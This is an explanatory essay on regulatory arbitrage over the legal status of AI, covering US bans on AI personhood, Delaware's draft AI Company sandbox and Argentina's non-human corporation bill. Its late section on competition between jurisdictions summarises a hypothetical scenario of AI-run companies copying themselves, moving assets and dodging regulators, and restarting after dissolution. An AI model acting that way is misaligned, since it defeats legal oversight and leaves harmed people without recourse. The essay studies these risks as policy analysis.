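# Regulatory arbitrage over the legal status of AI systems

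## Background: which law applies to an AI system and what a firm can move

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a more lenient jurisdiction's rules apply, while keeping its economic substance much the same. Firms have long done this with taxes, ships and banking. AI gives them another opportunity because jurisdictions have begun to differ on the legal status of AI systems. Some US states forbid AI personhood, while Delaware and Argentina are considering allowing companies managed by AI. How much a firm can gain from these differences depends on which country's law applies to its AI system and what the firm would have to move to change that.

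A firm might register in country A, train a model in B, run it on servers in C and sell access to users in D. Each country could claim authority to regulate the firm based on a different connecting factor, the legal term for a fact that ties a case to a legal system. A is the place of registration, whose law usually governs a company's internal organisation, such as how it appoints directors. B can treat the training run as conduct within its territory. C has the servers, and D has the customers and probably most of the people the system could harm.

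A firm's home state (A) is the jurisdiction where it is registered or established. A host state (D) is one where people use the firm's products or feel their effects. Nearly every country is a host state, but few are home to a leading AI developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and 24.2% to China.

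For contracts and accidents, courts choose between the four countries' laws using private international law, also called conflict of laws, which *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* describes as the rules that determine which country's law applies to cross-border private relationships. Regulatory statutes mostly define their own scope. *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm* (Cappiello, 2026) observes that the EU has legislated on AI safety, risk and liability but left applicable law and jurisdiction largely unaddressed. A firm may therefore know that the EU's AI Act covers it without knowing which country's accident law a victim will invoke.

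Lawyers also disagree about which factor should determine the law that applies to an AI system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems that obey the law, lists several candidates: the place where the system operates, the location of its servers, the jurisdiction of its developer, deployer or user, and the location of the people it affects. The paper also leaves open who would choose among them, which could be legislators, courts, developers or users.

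### What is cheap to move

Registration is usually the cheapest of these facts to change. The firm can file papers in another country, and perhaps set up a new parent company there, without moving its engineers.

A firm that rents its servers can also change their location, so if it dislikes a rule that depends on where a server is, it can rent one somewhere else. Classical conflict of laws, following the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, supposed that every legal relationship has a "seat" in a particular state. According to *Jurisdiction over Ubiquitous Copyright Infringements* (2026), cloud computing disrupted that method and helped make the location of servers irrelevant as a territorial link.

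The place of training is harder to change, because a large model needs many chips, a lot of power and many skilled staff. But the firm chooses the place before training begins and can't change it afterwards, and that choice can decide a lawsuit. Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then withdrew a key part of its case during the trial. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette* that Getty had admitted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The law firm Sidley, in *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, summarises the principle as "no UK act, no UK infringement". Getty's appeal, which Pinsent Masons discusses in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, is about the meaning of "infringing copy", not where the training happened. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial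 intelligence*, finds a similar tension in the EU, which wants to set AI standards for the world but whose copyright law applies only within its borders.

Users are different, because the firm cannot move them. It can only give them up. Lawmakers who want a rule to be hard to escape therefore tie it to the market. California's AI laws follow the location of the user and ignore the company's registration, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains: one statute covers communications with "persons in California", another covers AI systems that are publicly accessible there and have over one million monthly users. Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act likewise applies to providers who place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established. In the fuller wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, the Act also reaches providers and deployers in third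 countries when the system's output "is used in the Union". (Firms sometimes apply such rules outside the EU too, the so-called Brussels effect.)

A single statute can use several factors. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) that are developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act still covers a developer who moves the training run out of New York but keeps offering the model there.

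### Arbitrage and its neighbours

People use "regulatory arbitrage" loosely, for almost any move away from a strict rule. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) uses the term to mean structuring activity to exploit gaps or differences between laws. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes the gap as one between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. An AI example would be a firm that sells an image generator in Britain but trains it abroad so that British copyright law does not apply to the copying involved. The product and the customers would be the same if the firm trained it in Britain. The territorial principle applies whether or not Stability AI had such a motive.

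Forum shopping is a narrower practice, in which a party chooses the court, regulator or registry it expects to be most favourable. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where a national authority lets a firm develop or test an AI system under supervision. The same Act governs all of them, but the authorities may differ in practice, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will exploit the differences they perceive. The European Commission can issue guidelines to give sandbox participation the same legal effects across the Union. This prevents fragmentation, but unless the authorities also become equally strict, it gives firms more reason to choose a lenient one, since the result will have the same legal effects in every member state.

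Evasion means breaking a rule that applies while escaping detection or enforcement. Aryan Sharma warns in *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that firms may operate from permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries. This may be lawful if the intermediary takes on the duties that the stricter country imposes. But a provider is evading the AI Act, which already applies to it, if it ignores the Act and uses a reseller to hide that people in the EU rely on its system's output.

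Governments ordinarily compete with one another for business. *Global AI Governance Overview* describes Utah's AI office, which can sign agreements with firms to soften the effect of regulation temporarily while they run pilots. A state that offers supervised testing on good terms may win business by regulating better, and a firm that goes there for that reason is not necessarily escaping regulation. Such competition is hard to distinguish from arbitrage in practice, because the same move can be competition by the government and arbitrage by the firm. Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026) draws the line where avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive edge. This test depends on consequences, so an outsider will often struggle to apply it before they occur.

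### Four meanings of an AI system's "status"

Arguments about the legal status of AI conflate several questions that a legislature can settle separately. In the most familiar sense, an AI system is a product that someone makes, sells and is responsible for. Świerczyński and Więckowski point out in *A Uniform Artificial Intelligence Statute* that liability rules will depend on whether the law continues to treat AI systems as things or gives some of them legal personality.

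An AI system may also manage a company. An AI-run company is an ordinary or special legal entity for which an AI agent makes the decisions. The entity is a legal person, but the agent is not. When the agent agrees to a contract on the company's behalf, the company owes the money, as it would if a human director had agreed to it. The agent itself has no property or debts. So a state that charters AI-run companies has not granted personhood to AI, and it could forbid AI personhood while still permitting these companies.

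Legal personhood would make the AI system itself a holder of rights or duties. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that buys data for market research, does not receive it, and sues the supplier. Today a human or a company would have to bring that claim, since AI systems do not count as legal persons, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of personhood, the fictional personhood of corporations and the legal identity of an individual human being. It argues that classing every future system as an object could threaten the coherence of the law in some cases, though not all.

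Lastly, an AI system might be a subject of welfare, a being whose interests the law protects. Discussions of model welfare concern this possibility. This protection does not require personhood. Laws against cruelty, for example, protect animals even though they cannot own property or sue.

Whether a firm can change the applicable law by relocating depends on the kind of status involved, because each kind tends to go with a different connecting factor. Product rules usually apply where the product is sold, and a firm cannot move its market. It can change where it is registered, which determines the rules on who may manage a company. Welfare rules would most naturally apply where developers train and run the system, so they would depend on the location of data centres. If one state grants an AI system a right as a legal person, that right has little effect abroad unless other states recognise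 it.

### When a move pays

A firm gains by moving if its savings on compliance exceed the cost of the move, plus the sanctions it should expect, plus the revenue it loses from markets that close to it. In symbols:

net gain = S − M − pF − R

S is the saving, M the moving cost, p the chance of a fine, F the size of the fine and R the lost revenue, all over the same period. (Lost profit would be a stricter measure than lost revenue, since a firm that leaves a market also stops paying to serve it.)

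Suppose, for illustration, that the move saves a firm 20m, costs 5m, and carries a 10% chance of a 50m fine, which is an expected cost of 5m. If every market stays open, the net gain is 20 − 5 − 5 = 10m. If a market worth 40m closes in response, the firm has a net loss of 30m. A firm that is unsure what the host state will do should move only if it puts the chance of closure below one in four.

The saving of 20m also assumes that the firm has moved whatever determines which law applies. Suppose that the costly rule depends on where users are, and the firm changes only its registration. If it keeps complying, it saves nothing and has wasted the 5m. If it stops complying, it saves the 20m but breaks a rule that still applies to it, so the chance of a fine should go up. At a 50% chance, it would lose 10m even if every market stayed open to it.

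For the largest developers, market access may matter far more than fines. The New York State Senate text caps the civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A "large frontier developer" has annual revenues above $500 million, so the first penalty is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. But the act also forbids such a developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and exclusion from New York would cost much more than the fines.

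Moving costs are the hardest term to estimate, because a firm usually cannot choose one law without taking on the rest of the jurisdiction. Pollman argues that arbitrage works best where it can. Facebook did this when it changed its terms of service so that its US headquarters, where privacy law was less strict, handled the data of 1.5 billion users previously served by its Irish office. In California, taxes and operating costs are high, but innovative companies stay for the mix of laws and resources, which they could not take with them if they left. Pollman adds that the public may punish a firm that dodges its obligations too visibly, as happened to Uber in 2017, and that some firms prefer to lobby to change the law where they are.

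In July 2017, US regulators signalled that they might treat sales of crypto tokens as securities offerings, which gave issuers a reason to move to Europe. Moving would probably have cost them little because, as *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) reasons, buyers could reach the sales from anywhere. Moving an AI service that runs on rented servers would similarly cost little, but moving a laboratory with thousands of staff and its own data centres would cost much more.

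OpenAI has said that regulatory arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the wider argument that countries must give up safety rules to keep pace. But a firm that wants lighter rules has good reason to say it might leave, whatever moving would cost. Strict rules can also have effects even if no firm moves. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses the term "regulatory flight" for organisations that choose not to develop a technology in certain regions because the rules there are stricter. Some of that work may never happen, and only the part that goes elsewhere would count as arbitrage.

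In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define regulatory arbitrage as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. This is narrower than Pollman's definition, under which a change of contract or registration can be enough. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often build AI systems in one jurisdiction for use in others, so harm may occur far from where they trained the system. They argue that without strong international coordination, countries will find it harder to deal with arbitrage and cross-border harms. Some governments also have much less capacity to regulate than others, and incompatible national standards can split markets or weaken safety measures.

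According to the same passage of the report, coordination constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules, and can require long negotiations between countries with different priorities and values. It also leaves governments less room to fit rules to their own cultural, economic and institutional circumstances. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendation, and they leave open whether, where and in what form countries need to coordinate.

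## Where AI may run a company and where the law denies AI personhood

So far, the differences over AI's legal status are mostly in the text of laws and proposals, not in practice. Four US states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have enacted laws that deny personhood to AI systems. Delaware has a draft law under which an AI agent could manage a company, and Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill with a similar aim. These proposals conflict with the four states' laws less than they may seem to, because under Delaware's draft the legal person is the company, not the agent.

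### What the exclusion laws forbid

Idaho's 2022 law was the first such law in the country, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. It began as the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), which the governor signed on March 31, according to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022). *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article on such statutes, mistakenly cites House Bill 647 as the bill that became law. Representative Tammy Nichols introduced that bill in February 2022, and the House returned it to committee on February 25, according to LegiScan's *ID H0647* (2022). The two bills had nearly the same content, but House Bill 647 denied personhood to "animals", while House Bill 720 denied it to "nonhuman animals".

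Idaho's statute, as given in Justia's *Section 5-346* (2023), denies personhood to environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Under its saving clause, this does not revoke the status of any corporation or other entity that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022. That date could matter if Idaho created a special kind of company for AI agents. The saving clause would not cover the new form, and an opponent could argue that it grants personhood to AI under another name. But nothing in the section removes the status of an ordinary Idaho company that takes its orders from an AI system.

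Utah's law, in force since May 1, 2024, applies to the state's own institutions. A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024). AI is first on the list, which also includes bodies of water, weather, plants and astronomical objects. The act defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or any other legal person, so the ban covers the kind of personhood that corporations have as well as the kind that human beings have.

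Utah's ban covers both the courts and the Legislature. The courts cannot repeal it, but it does little to restrain the Legislature, since a later Legislature could repeal it in the same act that gave an AI system some right. The word "recognize" in the ban presumably also covers a status that another state or country has granted.

Under Tennessee's law, which dates from April 2026, the word "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). One House vote on it went 93 to 2. The sponsors had also wanted to specify that such systems are not "life" or "natural persons", according to their description of the bill in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). North Dakota had already amended its general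 definition of "person" to exclude AI in 2023.

A definition of "person" that excludes AI systems, like Tennessee's, denies them every power that a statute gives to a person, such as holding land or managing a company. It also exempts them from every statute that forbids a person to do something. This does little harm while a human or a company is responsible for each system, because the prohibition still applies to them. If a system ever acted with nobody responsible for it, the prohibition would apply to no one.

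The texts from Idaho, Utah and Tennessee keep AI systems from owning property or holding an office only indirectly, by denying them the legal personhood that both usually require. They do not stop a human manager from doing whatever an AI system recommends.

Legislators in Oklahoma, Ohio and Kentucky have also proposed laws denying AI personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, goes further than the laws already enacted. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. The bill would contradict the central idea of Delaware's draft, while Idaho's law is only in tension with the draft.

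### Whether the exclusion laws are premature

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* recounts that Nichols warned fellow Idaho legislators about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Freedom Foundation made a more sober argument for House Bill 720, that property rights include the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. Owners lose some of that control if their property becomes a legal person. For example, a developer can now delete or retrain a model at will, but might not be able to if the model had rights.

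The Tennessee sponsors, Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, cite companies that have appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office, and deaths linked to AI companions. These concerns are serious but have little to do with personhood. The AI companions had no legal standing when the deaths occurred, and a legislature that wants to prevent more deaths would do better to put duties on the companies that sell the companions. An election statute can settle who may appear on a ballot.

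A stronger argument for exclusion is that a statute keeps the decision about AI rights with elected lawmakers. Without one, judges could extend rights to AI systems one case at a time, by analogy with corporations. A statute is also easier to pass now, before any firm's business depends on its AI system having rights.

The critics argue that nobody knows yet what future systems will be like. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* argues that treating all of them as objects could make the law incoherent in some cases. A more practical problem with Utah's law is that it defines personhood to include obligations, so it seems to rule out even a limited status that would help victims. If Utah wanted to let injured people sue an AI agent directly and collect from a fund set aside for the purpose, the Legislature would first have to amend its ban, because the agent would have a legal obligation,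 which counts as personhood.

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) oppose banning AI agents from doing business because they think a ban is unlikely to succeed and the activity would move offshore. Idaho, Utah and Tennessee have not imposed such a ban. Both writers have a stake in Delaware's scheme. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the state's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership that is developing it.

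It is fair to call these statutes premature, but the harm seems modest because a legislature can amend or repeal them later. The benefit is also modest, since no state was about to make an AI system a person.

### What software can already run

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna decides on its inventory, prices and daily operations, and hires its employees. Existing law allows this as long as a person or company remains legally responsible.

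Some lawyers think that software can go further and run a company without human control. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez cite a 2023 essay in *Science*, co-written by Nay, that found no clear bar to this in several states' laws. The law professor Shawn Bayern had earlier worked out a method using the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can arrange its management largely as they like. A founder sets up an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do what the software decides, and then withdraws as its only member. No statute plainly authorises the result, so a court might dissolve the company or hold the founder liable.

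A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain. Typically, holders of digital tokens vote on proposals and the software carries out the result. If a DAO has no legal form, its members may be personally liable for its debts, as partners are, and it can't easily sign a lease or own a building. Wyoming therefore recognises DAOs as LLCs, and the Marshall Islands also gives them legal standing, as Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* notes. Wyoming's statute lets members share management with smart contracts (programs that run automatically on a blockchain) and requires that someone be able to upgrade them.

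Software can already make some decisions for a Wyoming company. But a smart contract applies rules its programmers wrote in advance, while an AI agent works out for itself how to reach a goal. An AI agent with a blockchain account could perhaps vote in a DAO, since the voting software does not check whether a voter is human. The law would presumably still treat whoever runs the agent as the member. According to Mentat, all these existing structures still assume that a human is involved at some point.

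### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's draft would make an AI agent a company's manager both legally and in practice. The state's corporation statute requires directors to be natural persons, so an AI agent cannot sit on the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation. The draft's new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox.

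A resolution directed the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2. Quinn reported on November 19 that no legislator had introduced it, and Spotlight Delaware expects one to do so in 2027. To pass, it will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees.

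**Admission.** A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, decides who may enter the sandbox. An applicant lists the Delaware rules it wants to be exempt from, and the agency that administers a rule can veto the request. Criminal and consumer protection laws always apply, and an AIC may not engage in banking. Nobody can appeal the committee's decision. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the group that studied the scheme, told Spotlight Delaware that firms' applications would show which exemptions they want.

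The Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its members, administer the sandbox and set the minimum capital. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it co-wrote the case for it. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of entity would be a huge benefit to the state. The Secretary may be reluctant to put that benefit at risk by setting the capital requirement high enough to deter firms.

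Each AIC has a single owner, called its "member". The sandbox accepts only entities organised under Delaware law, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. A person who wants an AIC must therefore first register an ordinary Delaware company to own it. This is cheap, and it also puts that person behind two layers of limited liability. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC. Nothing in the draft seems to stop an AIC from owning an LLC that owns another AIC, though the committee could refuse the application.

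The AI agent manages the company and must document each of its actions in a signed record. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The owner can retrain the agent without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays correct. If the company loses its agent, the owner must designate a new one within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

Many legal wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. Fraud, for example, usually requires that the speaker knew a statement was false, and it is hard to prove what a software system knew. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

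Suppose an AIC sells used machines and its agent assures a buyer that they have no defects, while an inspection report in the agent's files lists several. The law presumes that the AIC knew what was in the report, so the buyer doesn't have to show that the agent "believed" anything. The phrase "can derive" may be too broad, since a model trained on much of the internet can derive many facts it never used in the transaction. A court would have to decide what evidence is enough to rebut the presumption.

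The presumptions do not apply to the owner. If the agent commits a fraud that the owner neither planned nor encouraged, the AIC is liable, and the owner's personal money is mostly safe.

**Capital.** That makes the size of the company's funds important. An AIC is "adequately capitalized" if it is a going concern, has sufficient capital for its business, can pay its debts as they fall due, and meets two numerical conditions:

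total assets > total liabilities + K, and cash (or equivalents) ≥ K

The draft gives no figure for K, the minimum capital amount. If K were $500,000 and the AIC had liabilities of $2 million, it would need more than $2.5 million in assets, including at least $500,000 in cash or close to cash. The draft permits liability insurance but does not require it.

The owner of any LLC has some protection from the company's debts. The AIC adds protection against a claimant's argument that the company was merely the owner's instrument, or that the agent was acting for the owner. Neither argument can succeed on its own if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the act. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join the sandbox.

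The owner loses the shield by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by allowing business that the owner knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. "Wilful" here also covers violations that the person should have known about. The owner can still be liable under other law for its own conduct.

A made-up example shows why the liability shield worries critics. An AI agent's project has a 95% chance of earning $300,000 and a 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm. Overall, the expected result is a loss of $215,000 (0.95 × $0.3 million − 0.05 × $10 million). But if the owner can lose only the $1 million in the company, the owner's expected result is a gain of $235,000 (0.95 × $0.3 million − 0.05 × $1 million). The owner would expect to lose money on the project only with more than $5.7 million at risk.

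However, other parts of the draft may undo much of the shield. The owner must add capital as needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor may enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. Because liabilities count in the capital test, a $10 million judgment would, on a literal reading, oblige the owner to put in most of $10 million, which is what the shield is supposed to prevent. A court might hold that the shield prevails, or that the duty ends if the owner dissolves the company, which the owner may do at any time. The drafters could settle the point in a sentence, and the scheme's risk depends heavily on which rule they choose.

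**Disclosure.** Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose who its owner is, that the liability shield applies, that Delaware does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. A counterparty that goes ahead accepts Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes. The draft permits tests only with counterparties and defines a counterparty as an entity, which again leaves out individuals. Read literally, it would let an AIC sell to businesses but not to consumers. That would be a substantial safeguard if the drafters intended it. Someone injured without having dealt with the AIC gets no warning, and the shield still protects the owner.

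**Secrecy.** An AIC's certificate of formation is public, so anyone can look up its owner and stated purpose. The records that firms submit to the sandbox's administrator or committee are not public, because the draft exempts them from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn regards this as the proposal's big transparency question. The administrator may share the records with other agencies, including federal and foreign ones. Interim public reports are optional.

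Each test must finish within 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it starts, and the whole act lapses 36 months after enactment unless the General Assembly extends it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say this would give legislators a full record on which to decide. But the committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test period ends, so it could arrive after the act has lapsed. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC from the sandbox into permanent law if the tests go well.

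TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer about the proposal on October 26, 2026, asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, said the shield was excessively generous and its justification underdeveloped. Supporters answer that an AIC at least gives victims a named company with money in it. That is better than an anonymous agent, but offers much less improvement over an ordinary firm that uses AI and is liable for what it does. The amount of money available will also be unknown until the Secretary of State sets K.

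### Argentina's company without shareholders

Argentina's President Javier Milei proposed in the *Financial Times* a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, with no requirement for a human shareholder, owner or director. By early July 2026 the government had sent Congress a bill that relies on humans more than Milei's proposal suggested, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The corporation could sign contracts and hold assets on its own, and human shareholders would be optional, but a human would still have to be responsible for its debts.

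Delaware makes nearly the opposite choice. An AIC must dissolve if it has no owner, but an owner usually isn't liable for its debts. The Argentine corporation could continue without shareholders, but someone would be exposed to its debts if it failed. A firm that mainly wants to limit its liability would probably prefer Delaware, while Argentina would suit a founder who wants a company that nobody owns.

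It is unclear who would take on the human role in Argentina. A person who answers for a company's debts without sharing in its profits has good reason to demand a fee and the power to stop the agent. If such people insist on that power, the non-human corporation will in practice have a human supervisor. If people with few assets sign for a small payment, their guarantee will be worth little to creditors. The bill's effect therefore depends on whether the law requires proof that the person can pay.

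### The regimes compared

None of these regimes provides a way to punish the AI system itself, which has no money to lose. Delaware could dissolve the company. Applicants must also swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent, but this requirement is more a safety measure than a penalty.

| Regime | Who decides | Who owns | Who pays | Who can be punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion laws (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Tennessee) | Humans in law, even if they follow an AI system's advice | People and companies | The company, and people for their own wrongs | People and companies |
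| Wyoming DAO | Members, together with smart contracts | Members | The company, from its assets | The company, and members for their own wrongs |
| Delaware AIC (draft) | An AI agent | One Delaware entity | The AIC, and its owner if an exception applies | The AIC, and its owner for fraud or wilful violations |
| Argentine non-human corporation (bill) | AI agents or robots | Shareholders, or nobody | The corporation, and a human who answers for its debts | Humans for their own wrongs, under general law |

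## Whether competition between jurisdictions lowers standards or improves them

Delaware and Argentina both hope that a new kind of company will bring them business from elsewhere. Lawyers have argued for almost a century about how such competition affects the law, and Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice, supplied two of the best-known images in the debate. In 1932 he wrote that a single state may serve as a laboratory, trying out new policies without risk to the rest of the country. A year later he described how states had competed to sell corporate charters, the documents that create companies, and called the race "one not of diligence but of laxity".

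Delaware's sandbox could test rules that other jurisdictions learn from, or it could start a competition that lowers standards. The outcome depends largely on who chooses the registry and who is harmed if its rules are poor.

### Why lenient registries might win

William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made the classic case against Delaware in 1974. Managers have great influence over where a company registers, and Delaware earns fees from each company that registers there. It therefore has a reason to write laws that favour managers over shareholders. States with stricter rules lose companies and their fees to Delaware. Cary wanted federal minimum standards so that no state could attract companies by going below them.

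LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, applies a similar argument to algorithm-controlled companies and expects a worse result. He argues that if companies want no regulation and can choose who regulates them, competition will end in "no meaningful regulation at all". Other scholars have worried less because they assume that company law affects only shareholders, directors and officers, who all joined voluntarily. LoPucki replies that the place of registration also determines who may control a company and what governments and the public can find out about it and its controllers. If one jurisdiction sells company registrations without asking who controls the companies, disclosure rules elsewhere become much less useful. A company can also change jurisdiction without moving anything physical, by setting up a second company in the new place, transferring its assets to that company and dissolving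 itself.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, worry about companies with no humans in charge, which they call machine corporations or M-corps. They regard the four state bans on AI personhood as "unstable" because a Delaware-style company would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. Those rights include spending money to influence elections, so an AI agent in control of an American company could do so too, as Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*.

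*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a scenario in which thousands of AI-run companies, called M-corps, are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the EU. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets within the regulator's reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. Human criminals use shell companies in much the same way, but an M-corp would not have to recruit someone to manage each new company, because software can copy itself.

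The law would also deter an M-corp less than a company run by people. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $3 million and carries a 20% chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $2 million, so breaking the rule is profitable on average. A human executive making the same calculation would also have to consider the chance of going to prison, while the worst an M-corp can face is a fine or dissolution.

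This argument is weaker if the M-corp has human owners. Prosecutors can still charge an owner who directed the crime or knowingly helped with it. They may struggle to prove it, though, because the evidence of what the company intended could be spread over millions of pages of an AI system's reasoning. A company with no human owner is more worrying. Argentina's bill would allow one, although a human would have to be responsible for its debts.

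The choice of the Marshall Islands is plausible because the country already competes for this kind of business. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, a local organisation called MIDAO helps DAOs register there. MIDAO's co-founder Bobby Muller, formerly the country's chief secretary, promises the lowest cost of incorporation and a supportive government. The country first passed a law for non-profit DAOs and later extended it to for-profit ones, according to Blockworks' *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home*. But a government that wants registration fees will not necessarily tolerate fraud. It is also unclear whether Marshallese law would accept a company run without any human involvement.

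The companies in the scenario need customers and bank accounts in America or Europe, which gives those governments some power over them. Hoel and Aguirre suggest the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could update them to cut M-corps off from banks. If that worked, a charter from a lenient registry would be worth much less. They also think a company should be allowed to operate only if a known person genuinely controls it and answers for what it does. They admit they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction may restrict companies formed in another, or how to prevent people from renting themselves out as the responsible human.

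In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expects similar behaviour from human-run AI businesses. In one example, a firm wants to sway an election in a neighbouring country with AI-generated misinformation, which its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from Ireland in a rented data centre in Brazil, and sends the profits to Guernsey. Nussbaum thinks American states will compete as countries do, since they already compete for trusts and company registrations. He expects the largest AI firms to have too much to lose from such schemes, but smaller and less scrupulous ones to get hold of capable models as running them becomes cheaper. That prediction has held up well, since anyone can now download models only a few months behind the best.

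### Why competition might improve the rules

Ralph Winter, a law professor, answered Cary in 1977 by arguing that if Delaware's law let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and their low share prices would attract takeover bids, after which the managers might lose their jobs. Managers therefore have a reason to register where the law treats investors well, and states that want their business have a reason to write such laws.

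Roberta Romano took a similar view in 1993, calling competition for charters the "genius of American corporate law" because it makes states responsive to investors and quick to update their rules. LoPucki rejects this view but concedes that it is dominant among academics. Others doubt that states compete much. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar found that no state except Delaware makes a significant effort to attract public companies.

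Winter's mechanism protects people who can lower the price of a company's shares. It does little for anyone else, which limits what we can infer from it about AI-run companies. The single owner of a Delaware AIC would have no managers to fear except the AI agent, and would benefit from the liability shield. Suppliers and lenders have some protection, because they can ask for payment in advance or charge more interest if the company has little capital. A pedestrian knocked down by the company's delivery robot never had a chance to bargain. Competition could therefore produce good rules for owners, decent ones for business partners and bad ones for strangers.

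Winter and Romano wrote about investors, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that competition also lets a state experiment. They point out that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation were also controversial before they became common. Delaware's officials could also suspend an AIC that misbehaves. This is a serious argument for a sandbox, but other states can learn from an experiment only if they can see the results, and the draft's secrecy rules would limit what they see.

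Another advantage of a supervised home is that whoever charters a company can also dissolve it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper that tries to reconcile rights for AI systems with safety, argues that AI-run corporations raise no special problem of control because governments have this power. According to LoPucki, American courts have held that only the chartering state's courts can dissolve a company. Delaware could therefore dissolve an AIC but not a Marshall Islands company, however much business that company did in Delaware.

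Dissolving a company doesn't delete the software that runs it, and in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario another copy would soon be running another company. A Delaware charter gives the state real control only if the owner can be found and the agent can't start again elsewhere.

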